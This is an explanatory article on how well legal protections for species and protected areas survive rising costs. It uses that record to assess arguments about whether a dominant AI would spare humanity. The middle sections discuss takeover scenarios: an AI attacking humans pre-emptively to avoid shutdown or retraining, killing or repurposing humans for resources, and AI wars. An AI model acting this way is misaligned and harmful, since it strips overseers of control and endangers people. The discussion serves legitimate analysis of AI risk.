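# Durability of species and habitat protections when their economic costs rise

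## What it means for a protection to hold

Governments protect wild species and places mainly by law. They set aside parks, forbid killing certain animals, and require builders to check how a new road or dam would affect rare wildlife before work begins. Most of these laws are in effect long-term promises, and the cost of keeping them may grow long after the lawmakers who made them have left office. How often do governments keep these promises when protecting a species or place becomes expensive?

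Whether protections hold when their costs rise matters to conservationists. It also matters to some people who think about artificial intelligence, because they hope that an AI far more powerful than humanity would keep humans alive much as humans conserve other species. Anyone who relies on that comparison needs to know how well humans have protected other species when doing so was costly, since it takes very little goodwill to spare a creature that is in nobody's way.

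A protection can hold in law, meaning nobody has repealed or loosened the rule. It can hold in practice, meaning the authorities enforce the rule and most people obey it. "Hold" can also mean that the species or habitat survives, which is presumably the purpose of the rule.

A protection can remain in law while enforcement falls short and the species declines. This has happened to the vaquita, a small porpoise that lives only in Mexico's upper Gulf of California and dies in gillnets, long walls of nylon mesh. Many of the nets are set for totoaba, a fish about the vaquita's size. Mexico restricted totoaba fishing in 1975, but the vaquita population still fell by about 99% between 1997 and 2018. In 2020 Mexico permanently banned gillnets across a large part of the upper Gulf. The Commission for Environmental Cooperation, a joint body of Canada, Mexico and the United States, reported in *CEC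 Publishes Factual Record on the Effective Enforcement of Environmental Law* (2025) that illegal fishing had effectively ended inside a core "Zero Tolerance Area" but continued outside it. Scientists estimated that 7 to 10 vaquitas were left in 2025.

In October 2026 Mexico cut the vaquita's gillnet-free area by 86%, from 11,106 to 1,562 square kilometers. The marine biologist Lorenzo Rojas-Bracho, who heads the international committee for the vaquita's recovery, defended the change. In Aristegui Noticias' *La ciencia detrás de la reducción del área de la vaquita marina* (2026), he argues that critics confuse the area regulated on paper with effective protection of the animals, and that patrols do more good where the vaquitas are. If he is right, the vaquita could be better protected in practice even though its legally protected area shrank. Conservation groups disagreed and sued. An appeals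 court has since granted limited temporary protection without restoring the 2020 area, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Mexican Court Grants Limited Protection to Vaquita, Recognizes Rules Rollback* (2026), a statement from one of the plaintiffs.

### Protected areas and how they shrink

A protected area is a defined place that people manage, by law or other effective means, for the long-term conservation of nature. Researchers call legal cutbacks to these areas PADDD, short for protected area downgrading, downsizing and degazettement.

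Suppose the law forbids mining in a national park that covers 100 square kilometers. If the legislature lets a company mine in one corner but keeps the park's boundaries, it has downgraded the park by loosening its rules. If it redraws the boundary to leave out the 30 square kilometers with the best ore, it has downsized the park. If it abolishes the park, it has degazetted it. (To "gazette" a park is to establish it officially.) Yosemite, one of the first modern parks, was both downgraded and downsized. *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters*, by Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues, recounts that the US Congress authorized road construction there in 1892 and cut the park by 30% in 1905 to make way for forestry and mining.

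PADDDtracker, an online database of these events, records only legal changes. It counts a change once a government has signed it into law, even if no mining follows. If Heron Valley's wardens stop patrolling and illegal quarries spread, the database does not count this as a downgrade, nor does it count the park's closure during a war as degazettement. It also excludes permits for activities the law already allowed. Golden Kroner and colleagues give the example of Bolivia, which authorizes extraction in certain protected areas when it creates them, so a later drilling permit there does not appear in the data.

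PADDD counts also include changes that few people would call a betrayal. A 2016 US rule that lets Native American tribes gather plants in national parks, if the ecological impact is insignificant, counts as a downgrade. Other events restore rights to people whom a park had displaced. A PADDD count can therefore measure broken promises only after someone has sorted the events by cause.

### Opportunity cost

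Wardens and patrol boats cost money, but the larger cost of a protection is often what people give up by leaving oil in the ground, timber uncut, or land unfarmed. Economists call this the opportunity cost.

The opportunity cost of a protection can change while the protection itself stays the same. Suppose Heron Valley is a park whose best alternative use is grazing worth $1 million a year. Geologists then find copper that would bring in $50 million a year. The park law and the number of wardens have not changed, but the opportunity cost of keeping the park is now fifty times as high. A rise in the price of copper or a new railway that made the ore easier to ship would have a similar effect.

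The ban on totoaba fishing is a real case of a costly protection. Martinez and Morland (2026) report in *World's Rarest Porpoise Battles Extinction As Mexico Shrinks Protected Area* that the fish's swim bladder, prized in Chinese medicine, can fetch up to $10,000 in Asia. The higher that price goes, the more a fisherman gives up by obeying the law. Fishermen broke the law first, and the government changed it only later. So a high price can defeat a protection even while the government's official commitment to it stays the same.

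Conflict between states can also raise the cost of protection, or at least the cost that officials claim. In 2026 the US Secretary of Defense argued that lawsuits over endangered species threatened to halt oil and gas production in the Gulf of Mexico, and that a halt would disrupt military readiness and benefit adversaries such as Iran and Russia. *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), a briefing by the US Congressional Research Service, describes how a committee of senior officials then exempted the industry from the relevant duties. One of the animals at stake was the Rice's whale, which numbered 51 at the latest estimate. The argument about the cost of protecting it had changed, although it had become no harder to protect.

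### How the Endangered Species Act works

Those duties come from the Endangered Species Act (ESA), a 1973 US law that protects species at risk of extinction. The Fish and Wildlife Service administers it for land and freshwater species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service does so for most marine ones. In October 2020 the ESA list held 2,363 species, of which 1,668 occurred in the United States (Sheikh, Ward and Crafton, 2021, *The Endangered Species Act*).

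A species generally gets no protection until one of the agencies lists it. The agency can start the process itself or respond to a petition from anyone outside the federal government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Legal Framework of the Endangered Species Act (ESA)* (2019) sets out the test for listing. A species is "endangered" if it is in danger of extinction throughout all or a significant portion of its range, and "threatened" if it is likely to become endangered in the foreseeable future. The agency must decide solely on the best scientific and commercial data about the species' status, so it cannot legally consider economic costs, such as those to a logging company. It can still delay a listing by finding that the listing is warranted but that other species have priority.

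The agency first considers economic costs when it designates critical habitat, which it normally does along with the listing. Critical habitat consists of areas essential to the species' conservation, whether or not the species lives there now. In choosing these areas, the agency must consider economic effects and national security as well as science. Rules that the Fish and Wildlife Service finalized in July 2026 explain how it will weigh these factors. It may exclude an area if the benefits of exclusion outweigh those of designation and, as *Trump admin gives economic interests more sway over wildlife protections* (Stevenson, 2026) explains, if the exclusion won't cause the species' extinction. Designation mainly affects projects that the federal government carries out, funds or permits, and does not turn the area into a park.

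Such projects go through consultation, under Section 7 of the Act. Say a federal agency wants to fund a bridge over a river where a listed mussel may live. It first assesses whether the bridge is likely to affect the mussel adversely. If not, and the wildlife agency agrees in writing, building can begin. If so, formal consultation follows, and the wildlife agency issues a document called a biological opinion, which can come out in several ways:

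- The bridge will not jeopardize the mussel, that is, threaten its continued existence, or damage its critical habitat. The project goes ahead, with a statement of how many mussels it may kill or harm along the way.
- The bridge as planned would cause jeopardy or damage critical habitat, but there is a "reasonable and prudent alternative", perhaps a different site or season. The project can go ahead in that form, again with a stated allowance for harm.
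- The bridge would do either of these things and no such alternative exists. The agency must then drop the project, break the law or seek a rare exemption.

A jeopardy finding often changes a project without stopping it, and the Rice's whale in the Gulf is an example of this middle outcome. In 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service found that oil and gas activities could jeopardize the whale without precautions, and its opinion included measures to prevent ships from hitting the animals. Until the exemption, the industry kept producing oil under those conditions.

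Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act binds federal agencies, while Section 9 forbids anyone to "take" an endangered animal, which covers killing, wounding, trapping, harassing and harming it. Plants get less protection. The Act mainly restricts trade in them and protects them on federal land, and elsewhere it applies when someone damages them in knowing violation of state law.

Two changes in July 2026 narrowed the ban. For decades the government had read "harm" to include the destruction of habitat. Under the new reading, companies may log or drill where protected animals live so long as they don't kill or injure the animals, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rolls back a key protection for imperiled wildlife* (2026). The Fish and Wildlife Service also stopped giving newly listed threatened species the same protection as endangered ones by default. It will now write a separate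 rule for each new threatened species, while those already listed keep their existing protection, according to Fortozo (2026), in *USFWS finalizes additional ESA reforms*.

A landowner whose otherwise lawful work would kill or harm a few listed animals can apply for an incidental take permit under Section 10. The application must include a habitat conservation plan that sets out the expected damage, the steps to reduce and offset it, and the alternatives the applicant rejected. The agency may grant the permit only if the plan has adequate funding and the losses will not appreciably reduce the species' chances of survival and recovery. The Environmental Law Institute counts more than 1,200 such plans, covering over 46 million acres.

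Violators face fines and sometimes prison. Private citizens can also sue to stop a violation or to force the government to act. The Congressional Research Service's *The Endangered Species Act* credits lawsuits with a major role in enforcement.

### Unconditional and price-sensitive commitments

A commitment is unconditional if its keeper honors it whatever the cost, and price-sensitive if the keeper honors it only until the cost passes some limit, whether low or very high.

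The Endangered Species Act (ESA) requires the government to ignore cost when listing a species but to consider it when designating critical habitat. The Act's ban on federal actions that jeopardize listed species reads as unconditional, and the Supreme Court treated it that way in 1978, when it stopped the Tellico Dam to protect a small fish called the snail darter. Congress had authorized and funded that dam, as the American Bar Association notes in its overview of the law. Congress then added a procedure for granting exemptions from the ban. The wording of a protection is weak evidence of how a government will act, because whoever wrote it can usually rewrite it.

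Conduct is better evidence, but mainly when costs are high, because the two kinds of commitment look identical while costs are low. If Heron Valley stayed intact for eighty years with only grazing at stake, we would learn almost nothing, since either kind of government would have kept the park. If the park survives the years after the copper is found, any limit the government has is probably above $50 million a year. If the legislature abolishes the park to get at the copper, that one failure is enough to show that the limit was lower and the commitment was never unconditional. No run of successes can prove that a limit doesn't exist, but successes at high cost can show that any limit must be high.

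The most useful cases are those where the cost jumped, little else changed, and researchers followed what happened whether or not the protection survived. Comparisons between places also help, because governments that respond to cost should cut protections back more where the land is worth more. Golden Kroner and colleagues cite research on the tropics that found cutbacks were more likely in larger protected areas and in those closer to population centers. The second finding fits if closeness to people is a fair stand-in for land value. They also cite work on Brazil, where governments were more likely to shrink or abolish areas that had already lost more forest. That finding is harder to interpret, since a government might give up such areas because they had less left to protect.

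A protection can also lapse because someone new takes charge of it. The federal government removed the default protection for threatened species in 2019, restored it in 2024 and removed it again in 2026. It adopted rules for excluding critical habitat in 2020, rescinded them in 2022 and has now reinstated them. These reversals followed changes of president, and the cost of protecting wildlife is unlikely to have risen and fallen on the same schedule.

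Motives are even harder to determine. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, presented the smaller gillnet zone as a way to protect biodiversity while letting fishermen make a better living. Rojas-Bracho saw it as a more sensible use of patrols. The biologist Gerardo Ceballos told Martinez and Morland that Mexico was "giving in to pressure from interested groups" and lacked the capacity to enforce even the reduced area. The decree clearly weakened protection because of its economic cost if Ceballos is right, and at least partly for that reason if Sheinbaum is, but it is hardly a retreat by Rojas-Bracho's account.

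## Three views on relying on a powerful agent's wish to conserve

It is hard to work out why Mexico shrank a gillnet zone, and harder to predict the motives of an agent that nobody has built. People who worry about artificial intelligence still try to predict the motives of a dominant agent, meaning an AI system or group of systems so powerful that humans would survive only if it allowed them to.

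Some leading researchers doubt that humans could stay in charge of a powerful agent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, warned in November 2026 that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Humans already have that kind of power over most other large animals, and have deliberately kept many of them alive. Some people find this hopeful, some think the comparison is misleading, and others would rather rely on law, property and trade than on anyone's goodwill.

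### A little care might be enough

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, made a detailed case for hope in a 2023 online debate. He was debating Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI.

Christiano says people kill weak creatures such as cows because they get something worthwhile out of it, and wouldn't do so for an arbitrarily small gain. He says people also care slightly about what the cows want. He calls this disposition "kindness" and measures it by the share of its resources an agent would spend helping weaker agents get what they want. He thinks humanity's share, across all existing weak creatures, is much more than one millionth.

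A millionth of humanity's resources is a low bar. The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so a millionth of it is about $100 million, while the US Fish and Wildlife Service alone has an annual budget of well over $1 billion. In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Christiano considers a trillionth, which is about $100 a year. He points out that most societies would spend more than that on many goals, including respect for gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

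Humans, the only minds of their kind observed so far, have this much kindness. As Christiano understands them, Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky think there is about a 90% chance that a powerful AI would have less than a trillionth, making it at least a million times less kind than humans. Christiano finds it odd to be so confident of this when the only known case is so much kinder.

He also has reasons to think that humans aren't a fluke. Human preferences are messy and vary both between people and within each person. If an AI's preferences are too, there are many chances for at least one of them to favor weaker creatures. A trait that uses a trillionth of an agent's resources barely handicaps it, so evolution and training would do little to remove it. Today's models also learn by imitating human-written text, and their developers reward them for treating people well.

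Christiano considers the objection that people ask whether AIs will be kind only because humans happen to be kind. Humans also like art, the objection goes, but it would be silly to conclude that AIs will too. He replies that kindness is different, because any species that built a powerful AI, kind or not, would want to know whether it was going to kill them.

Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents of human history that might explain human kindness, such as needing to trade favors and using empathy to predict what others will do. Christiano thinks the list helps his own case, because if ten unrelated accidents each made humans a bit kinder, other minds probably had their own accidents with the same effect.

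One counterargument did impress Christiano. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not very clever, and has had little time to remove it since they became smarter. Developers, by contrast, keep training an AI as it gets smarter. Christiano grants that an AI would eventually lose its kindness if its training included enough cases where kindness was a serious liability. He doubts that ordinary training would penalize kindness in that way, but the worry is reasonable, since developers train models hard to succeed at tasks and other people can be an obstacle to success.

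#### What Christiano does not promise

The kindness Christiano has in mind covers a trivial effort on behalf of a weak species, not a big sacrifice. In the terms used earlier, it is a price-sensitive commitment with a very low limit. The hope is that sparing humanity would require giving up even less than that limit. He guesses that an AI would gain only a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing everyone.

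He also put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He thinks the most likely cause is a war between AI systems, rather than an indifferent AI killing people just to use their resources. In such a war, a lead of a few days could decide who wins, so neither side could be careful with the Earth without risking defeat. A fairly weak AI might also kill people because it had no gentler way to stop them from interfering, or an AI might have a goal that leaves no room for humans, such as turning this particular planet into a giant data center. A little kindness would be of limited use in any of these cases, because killing humans, or at least neglecting them, would bring the AI a large benefit.

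Christiano has since become more worried about takeover itself. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes a lecture he gave in Toronto in November 2026, in which he said that if AI development continues as fast as possible, the chance of a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if humans could not keep their environment habitable. Even if everyone lived, he said, a takeover would more or less end human self-determination. Days later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of takeover within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He has joined OpenAI's board but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

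The newer coin-flip figure is the chance that a takeover happens, while the 50% from 2023 is the chance that billions die if it does. "Reasonably likely" is consistent with the 2023 figure but doesn't update it. If both figures still hold, the chance of a takeover within three years that kills billions is about one in four, assuming development at full speed. Christiano therefore still sees a serious risk, but he disagrees with Soares and Yudkowsky that a takeover would almost certainly lead to death.

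Critics have pointed out that humans spend far more on harming animals than on helping them. A person may give a little money to an animal charity and a lot to the chicken industry. Christiano's argument allows for this, since he says that people kill animals when doing so serves their other goals. But then a small amount of kindness protects a creature only if the more powerful party has no stronger wish that conflicts with it, and nobody knows whether that would be true of an agent more powerful than humans.

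Kindness in Christiano's sense also differs from a conservation ethic, which is a disposition to make some sacrifice to keep other *kinds* of living things in existence. A government can save a species of deer while letting hunters shoot thousands of them. An AI with only a conservation ethic might be satisfied with a few thousand humans in a reserve, whereas one with Christiano's kindness would care what those humans wanted. The history of wildlife protection is therefore indirect evidence for his view, since it can show how much people will give up for the weak but little about whether they respect what the weak would choose.

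#### Musk and the chimpanzees

Elon Musk, whose company xAI developed the Grok models, has drawn the comparison with wildlife more directly. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host remarked that humans are trying to understand the universe but aren't expanding the territory of chimpanzees. Musk replied that people have made protected zones for chimpanzees, and that humans could exterminate them all but "we've chosen not to do so."

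Musk bases his hope on an AI's curiosity more than its kindness. He wants Grok to have the goal of understanding the universe, and he thinks an AI with that goal would want to see what becomes of humanity. He made a similar argument in 2023, that a superintelligence would find humanity more interesting than its absence (Fortune, 2023). He also argues that an AI would gain very little by killing everyone, since the resources this freed up would let it build only a few more robots. He doesn't expect humans to control an AI vastly more intelligent than they are, but he hopes to give it the right values beforehand. He describes his claims as probable, not certain.

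The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why an AI would settle for humans if it could turn them into something more interesting. Musk answered that many identical robots would be dull and that the AI would lose the information humanity contains. His answer addresses identical robots, but a curious AI might still prefer a planet full of varied new creatures to one with humans.

Chimpanzees are also an uncomfortable example, because they are still endangered. In an earlier interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk himself warned that one possible outcome for people was to end up like the other primates, which he said humans had pushed into small habitats that were "sort of like big cages". More recently he has sounded less attached to human survival. *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, a critical essay by Torres (2026), reproduces an October 2026 post in which Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence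 to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers thought he meant that AI should replace humanity, although in the podcast he had called himself "very pro-human" and said he wanted humans to be "along for the ride".

### Why the comparison might fail

Yudkowsky and Soares use a two-step argument to reject the hope that an AI would conserve humans. The argument appears in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

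They mainly argue that an AI probably wouldn't want to conserve anything in the way humans do. They expect training to leave it with strange and complicated desires of its own. The human wish to preserve nature seems to them a quirk of our species, and they see no particular reason for an AI to share it. If they are right, even many well-kept national parks give us no reason to expect an AI to conserve anything, because the parks are evidence only about humans.

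They then suppose that an AI did end up with a humanlike wish to preserve nature. They still think things would go badly, because human conservation is selective. People rally to protect pandas, while species such as the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog get little attention and die out. Many people would also be glad to lose some animals, such as the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

Parasites are their most interesting example. Screwworm fly larvae eat the flesh of living animals. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many people with unlimited technology would alter the fly rather than leave it as it is, perhaps so that its bite came with an anesthetic or so that it laid its eggs in plants. Some governments have already gone further. In the twentieth century, the United States eradicated the screwworm from its territory by releasing huge numbers of sterilized males.

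By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might dislike parts of it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a new breed of humans with music or loneliness edited out. The AI would preserve something, but perhaps not what people mean when they hope to survive.

They worry that even if conservation cost nothing, the AI's choice of what to preserve would reflect all of its other desires. They note that conservation often loses when it competes with other human goals, but they set this aside because better technology might let people have both.

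US law offers mixed evidence on whether people protect species selectively. The Endangered Species Act's definition of an endangered species excludes insect pests whose protection would pose an overwhelming risk to people. But the Act also covers mussels and small fish that hardly anyone finds beautiful. People can evidently adopt a general rule that protects species they have never heard of, at least when they do so before they know what it will cost.

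#### Hawking's anthill

In a 2015 question-and-answer session on Reddit, the physicist Stephen Hawking said that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably has nothing against ants, but will still flood an anthill if it is in the area to be flooded. He didn't want humanity to end up in the ants' position.

Hawking's builder can harm ants without malice, simply by pursuing a project and not caring about them. Soares also assumes indifference in *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he asks what an AI would do if it didn't care about people at all. It could burn the living world for energy, or use so much of the sun's light that the Earth froze. It would also have a reason to kill people deliberately, because humans who had built one superintelligence might build a second that could be a real rival.

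Christiano accepts that complete indifference could be fatal. He would presumably ask what it costs to move the anthill and whether the builder cares too little to pay it. Hawking's story doesn't cover that. It also concerns one colony of ants, not the last of a species, and conservation law generally doesn't protect a single colony of common ants. A better test would be a dam that threatened an animal's only habitat, as the Tellico Dam seemed to.

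#### A better use for the same resources

Soares also replies to Christiano that even if the AI does set aside a trillionth of its resources for weaker creatures, it might use them for something similar to humans that it likes better.

He illustrates this with fish. He says he might pay $5 for all the fish in the world to get what they want, but not if he could use the same $5 to help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. People who like fish as they are would see the second plan as a way of getting rid of them.

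Christiano compares the resources needed to spare humans with everything else the AI owns, and the share looks tiny. Soares compares sparing humans with the next-best use of those same resources, which might be a set of improved or simplified humans. The AI could prefer that use however few resources ordinary humans need. Wildlife managers sometimes face a similar choice. On the Columbia River, the US government built hatcheries to make up for salmon runs that dams had damaged, and people still argue about whether hatchery fish adequately replace wild ones.

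Christiano answers that this is not how people normally help others. If you try to help some creatures and they hate what you propose, you try something else. He asks the reader to imagine a weaker species that can talk and is wondering whether newly arrived humans will murder everyone. Decent humans would ask the creatures what they wanted, learn that they didn't want to die, and leave them alive, without needing a perfect theory of their deepest values.

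Soares thinks there is a subtler danger, that the creatures might agree to every step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start, as a teenager might if someone granted all of his wishes. But he said the exchange made him slightly more inclined to think that an AI with random goals would keep humans around and warp them instead of killing them.

Christiano's argument is more convincing on bare survival. Not wanting to die is about the simplest human preference, and an AI that considered human preferences at all would be unlikely to miss it. Soares's point is stronger when the AI values humanity as a curiosity or a work of art, which is closer to how people value pandas and to what Musk hopes for.

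### Law and trade instead of goodwill

Others think humans shouldn't stake their survival on an AI's feelings about them. The economist Robin Hanson argued this in a 2009 essay, *Prefer Law to Values*. He compares living among very capable robots to choosing a foreign country to retire in. You will have few skills to sell there, and the locals may have odd customs, but the most important thing is that they are law-abiding enough to leave your property alone.

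Hanson expects an economy of advanced machines to be so rich that even a small share of it would keep humans in comfort. He also thinks the machines would need law to keep the peace among themselves. If the same law protected human owners, the machines would have a selfish reason to uphold it, because seizing one group's property would weaken a norm they all relied on. Any AI that was not the strongest would then have reason to fear losing its own property.

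The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a way to get there in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They start from the worry that humans and AIs with different goals would each have a reason to strike first. Humans might shut down or retrain an AI they distrusted, and an AI that expected this might try to disable the humans first.

In a made-up example, peace is worth 3 points to each side. A surprise attack gives the attacker 4 and the victim 0, and if both attack, each gets 1. The AI does better by attacking whether the humans stay peaceful (4 points instead of 3) or attack (1 instead of 0). The humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

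Salib and Goldstein would change the payoffs by giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Suppose trade under these rules adds 2 points to each side's gain from peace. Peace is then worth 5 to each side, more than the 4 it would get by attacking a peaceful partner. Attacking would still be the best response to an attack, so these rights don't guarantee peace, but they make it possible even between sides that don't care about each other. Small deals can also build trust over time, since a side that breaks one loses the profit from later ones.

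None of this closely resembles conservation, because wild animals can't own land or sign contracts, and their survival depends on what humans decide. The nearest equivalent in wildlife law is the citizen suit, in which someone with legal power takes the side of a species that has no power of its own.

#### What if humans have nothing to offer?

Trade protects people only while a stronger party gains more from trading with them than from taking what they have. Soares argues that an AI would eventually gain more from taking. People keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn the same matter into something more useful, but a sufficiently capable AI could take humans apart and use the matter to build a better trading partner.

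He also mentions horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived. Those that remain are mostly around because some people like them. If humans became no more economically useful than horses are now, they too would depend on the goodwill that Hanson hoped to do without.

Economists sometimes answer with comparative advantage, the principle that a less productive party can still gain from trade if the more productive one has better things to do. The principle is true, but it doesn't guarantee that the less productive party will earn enough to live on. In 1950 a horse could still pull a cart, but its work was often worth less than its feed.

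In the example above, suppose the AI becomes so strong that an attack would bring it 10 points, while trade with humans adds almost nothing. Peace then fails even with every right in place. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because humans by definition can't punish a dominant agent for breaking a deal. Contracts and property seem most useful earlier, while AIs still need something from people or have reason to fear them.

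The argument about weakening property norms is somewhat stronger, because it concerns what AIs need from one another. But owners can respect each other's property and still exclude outsiders. European settlers in North America enforced property law among themselves while taking land from Native Americans, and in 1823 the US Supreme Court held that private buyers could not get valid title by purchasing land directly from tribes. Hanson's argument is more convincing if humans and AIs share one legal system from the start and their property is mixed together, because then nobody could exclude humans without rewriting rules that the AIs also used.

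Christiano places more hope in a stranger kind of bargain than in kindness alone. Humans who kept control of their future might create simulated worlds in which an AI wrongly believed that it had taken over, and then reward it if it behaved well. An AI that couldn't be sure whether it was in such a simulation might spare people as a precaution, since doing so would take few of its resources. Soares has argued against relying on trades of this sort. They would also require some chance of humans keeping control, which is largely what the trades were supposed to replace.

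### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Nobody can test these views on a superintelligence and then go back and choose one. But each rests on assumptions about how protection works, and people have been protecting other species for long enough to check some of those assumptions.

One question is whether rising costs make governments withdraw protection. Parks lost to mines and farms, which critics of the conservation analogy often cite, may be weaker evidence against Christiano's argument than they seem. Suppose that Heron Valley is in a country with an economy of $50 billion a year, and that the copper under the park would bring in $50 million, a thousandth of that. Abolishing the park to get the copper would show that the government was unwilling to give up a thousandth of the country's income, but it might still have given up a millionth, or $50,000. The extinction of species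 that could have been saved very cheaply would be stronger evidence against the argument.

It also matters whether the protections that lasted were cheap. Examples of cheap protections might be enough to support Christiano's view, which requires only a trivial effort from the powerful agent. Anyone who expects that preserving humans would take a lot of resources, or that an AI would be in a hurry, needs examples of protections that lasted despite high economic costs.

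Hawking's dam illustrates direct conflict, where a project can go ahead only if some species loses its home. The most informative cases are those where no change of site or design would help, especially if officials had to choose publicly and give their reasons. These cases also more closely resemble the wars and takeovers in which Christiano thinks most of the deaths would occur.

The durable protections may have lasted because people felt affection for the animals, or because courts, landowners, tourist businesses and voters defended them, some for reasons other than affection. If affection was the main reason, the record would support Christiano more than Hanson. If protections lasted mainly because somebody had the power to defend them, humans living under a dominant AI would need a defender too, and it is unclear who that would be.

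Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI's desires would probably be so unlike ours that the human record on conservation can't predict them. Christiano gives the record more weight, because humans are the one example available and because AI models learn from what humans have written. This part of the dispute is about how training shapes an AI's motives, so better conservation data won't settle it. But the data can show what to expect if Christiano is right and an AI turns out to care about weaker creatures roughly as much as people do.

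## How often protected areas are cut back, and whether cost explains it

Governments have cut back protected areas thousands of times, most often to make way for projects such as roads, dams and mines. Protection may weaken once it becomes expensive, but a list of cutbacks can't establish this because it leaves out the parks that became just as expensive to protect and were not cut back.

### Thousands of cutbacks

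The standard count comes from Golden Kroner and colleagues (2019). They searched legal archives and consulted experts in the United States and the nine countries of Amazonia, then added records from 66 other countries. Some of those records came from equally systematic searches, and others were chance finds or tips from the public.

By this count, 73 countries enacted 3,749 cutbacks in 3,048 protected areas between 1892 and 2018. Governments loosened the rules 2,705 times, shrank an area 698 times and abolished one 346 times, so nearly three-quarters of the cutbacks took no land out of protection. The rest ended protection for 519,857 square kilometers, slightly more than the area of Spain. The looser rules applied to 1,659,972 square kilometers. Some places appear in both figures, so the total area affected is about 1.96 million square kilometers, roughly the area of Mexico.

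The researchers knew the immediate cause of 3,015 cutbacks. Of these, 62% involved industrial-scale extraction or development. Most of that group (1,339) involved infrastructure, and the rest included mines, oil wells, logging and large farms. Another 28% of the 3,015 involved local pressures such as villages, land claims and subsistence. Of the 3,710 cutbacks with a known date, 2,898 (78%) happened in 2000 or later.

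PADDDtracker's newer totals show more than 4,400 enacted events in 74 countries up to 2020, covering an area nearly as large as India. The proportions have barely changed, with 61% of events tied to industrial-scale uses and 77% dating from 2000 or later. A figure of 4,962 events is also cited, but it comes from Conservation International's *PADDDtracker Data Release Version 2.1* (2021), which includes proposals as well as enacted cutbacks.

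#### One decision, many events

The researchers found 269 events in the United States, 186 of which came from a single 2016 rule that lets tribes gather plants in national parks. Only 34 events involved industrial-scale uses, including the 1950 reduction of Joshua Tree for mining and a 1986 change that allowed ski facilities in eight national forests. The US total is therefore a poor measure of commercial pressure on parks.

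If anything, though, the plant rule makes the worldwide figures understate the role of commerce. Without those 186 events, the industrial share rises from 62% to about 67%, and the share since 2000 falls only from 78% to 77%.

A larger problem is that 89% of events worldwide came from legal acts that changed several protected areas at once. If a legislature passes one law that permits mining in fifty parks, the database records fifty events, even though the legislators made one decision and may have had only two or three of the parks in mind. Reforms of national law are why cutbacks have affected 85% of Colombia's protected areas and 43% of Peru's, and those governments later reversed many of the changes. The number of events is therefore a reasonable measure of how many parks lost some protection, but a poor measure of how often a government decided that a particular park cost too much.

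The share attributed to each cause changes again when cutbacks are measured by area. *Protected Areas Under Threat* (2025), a study of Myanmar, includes a global comparison of 2,186 cutbacks from 1989 to 2020, excluding those that governments had reversed or that had no recorded size. Infrastructure accounts for 1,156 of these events but only 17% of the area. Subsistence accounts for 260 events and 21% of the area, and 62 events with several causes at once account for another 40%. These totals depend heavily on a few very large events. The largest covered 740,275 square kilometers, almost 30% of the total area.

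#### What the archives miss

The same study gives an idea of how many cutbacks are missing from PADDDtracker, which had one event for Myanmar. The researchers searched the national archives, the official gazette and forestry records and found 73, all reductions in size. Common reasons included villages and farmland, and the government also handed over some land for military and religious use.

The database grew from 601 events in 2014 to 721 in 2017 and 4,597 in 2019. The last jump happened because researchers searched more countries and found more laws that affected many parks at once, not because governments cut back parks six times as often. Some of the apparent surge since 2000 probably has similar explanations, since recent laws are easier to find and there are now far more parks to cut. But some of it looks real. In the Brazilian Amazon, where researchers have searched carefully, governments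 made very few cutbacks before 2000 and then shrank or abolished 25 protected areas between 2009 and 2012.

### How much of the protected estate has gone

The half a million square kilometers that governments removed from protection is a small share of the world's protected areas. Around the time of the 2019 count, protected areas covered about 14.9% of land and inland waters and 7.3% of the sea, according to *Protected area downgrading, downsizing, and degazettement as a threat to iconic protected areas*. That is roughly 20 million square kilometers on land and 26 million at sea. Measured against the total before the removals, the loss is about 1%, or about 2.5% of the land total if all of it was on land. The second figure is probably closer, because researchers have searched the records of marine areas less thoroughly.

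Missing records are unlikely to greatly change the share of land that has kept its legal protection. The 73 cutbacks in Myanmar removed protection from 1,231 square kilometers, about 0.25% of the total area recorded as losing it worldwide. Even if the true worldwide total were four times the recorded figure, more than 90% of the land would still be legally protected.

Some places have had severe losses that the world average does not show. Myanmar's Pidaung Wildlife Sanctuary lost 83% of its area. Cutbacks of some kind have affected 20% of Australia's protected areas on land and 43% of those in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Brazil has lost nearly 7% of its main system of protected areas, according to *What Drives the Erasure of Protected Areas* (Keles, Delacote and colleagues, 2020).

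The small worldwide share shows that governments rarely abolish protection on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence that they keep protections that are expensive, since many parks lie on land that few people wanted. Most parks are also young. There were only a handful in 1900, and Protected Planet's *May 2026 update of the WDPCA and GD-PAME* (2026) lists 312,883. There has been little time for anyone to discover a valuable resource, such as copper, under a park created ten years ago.

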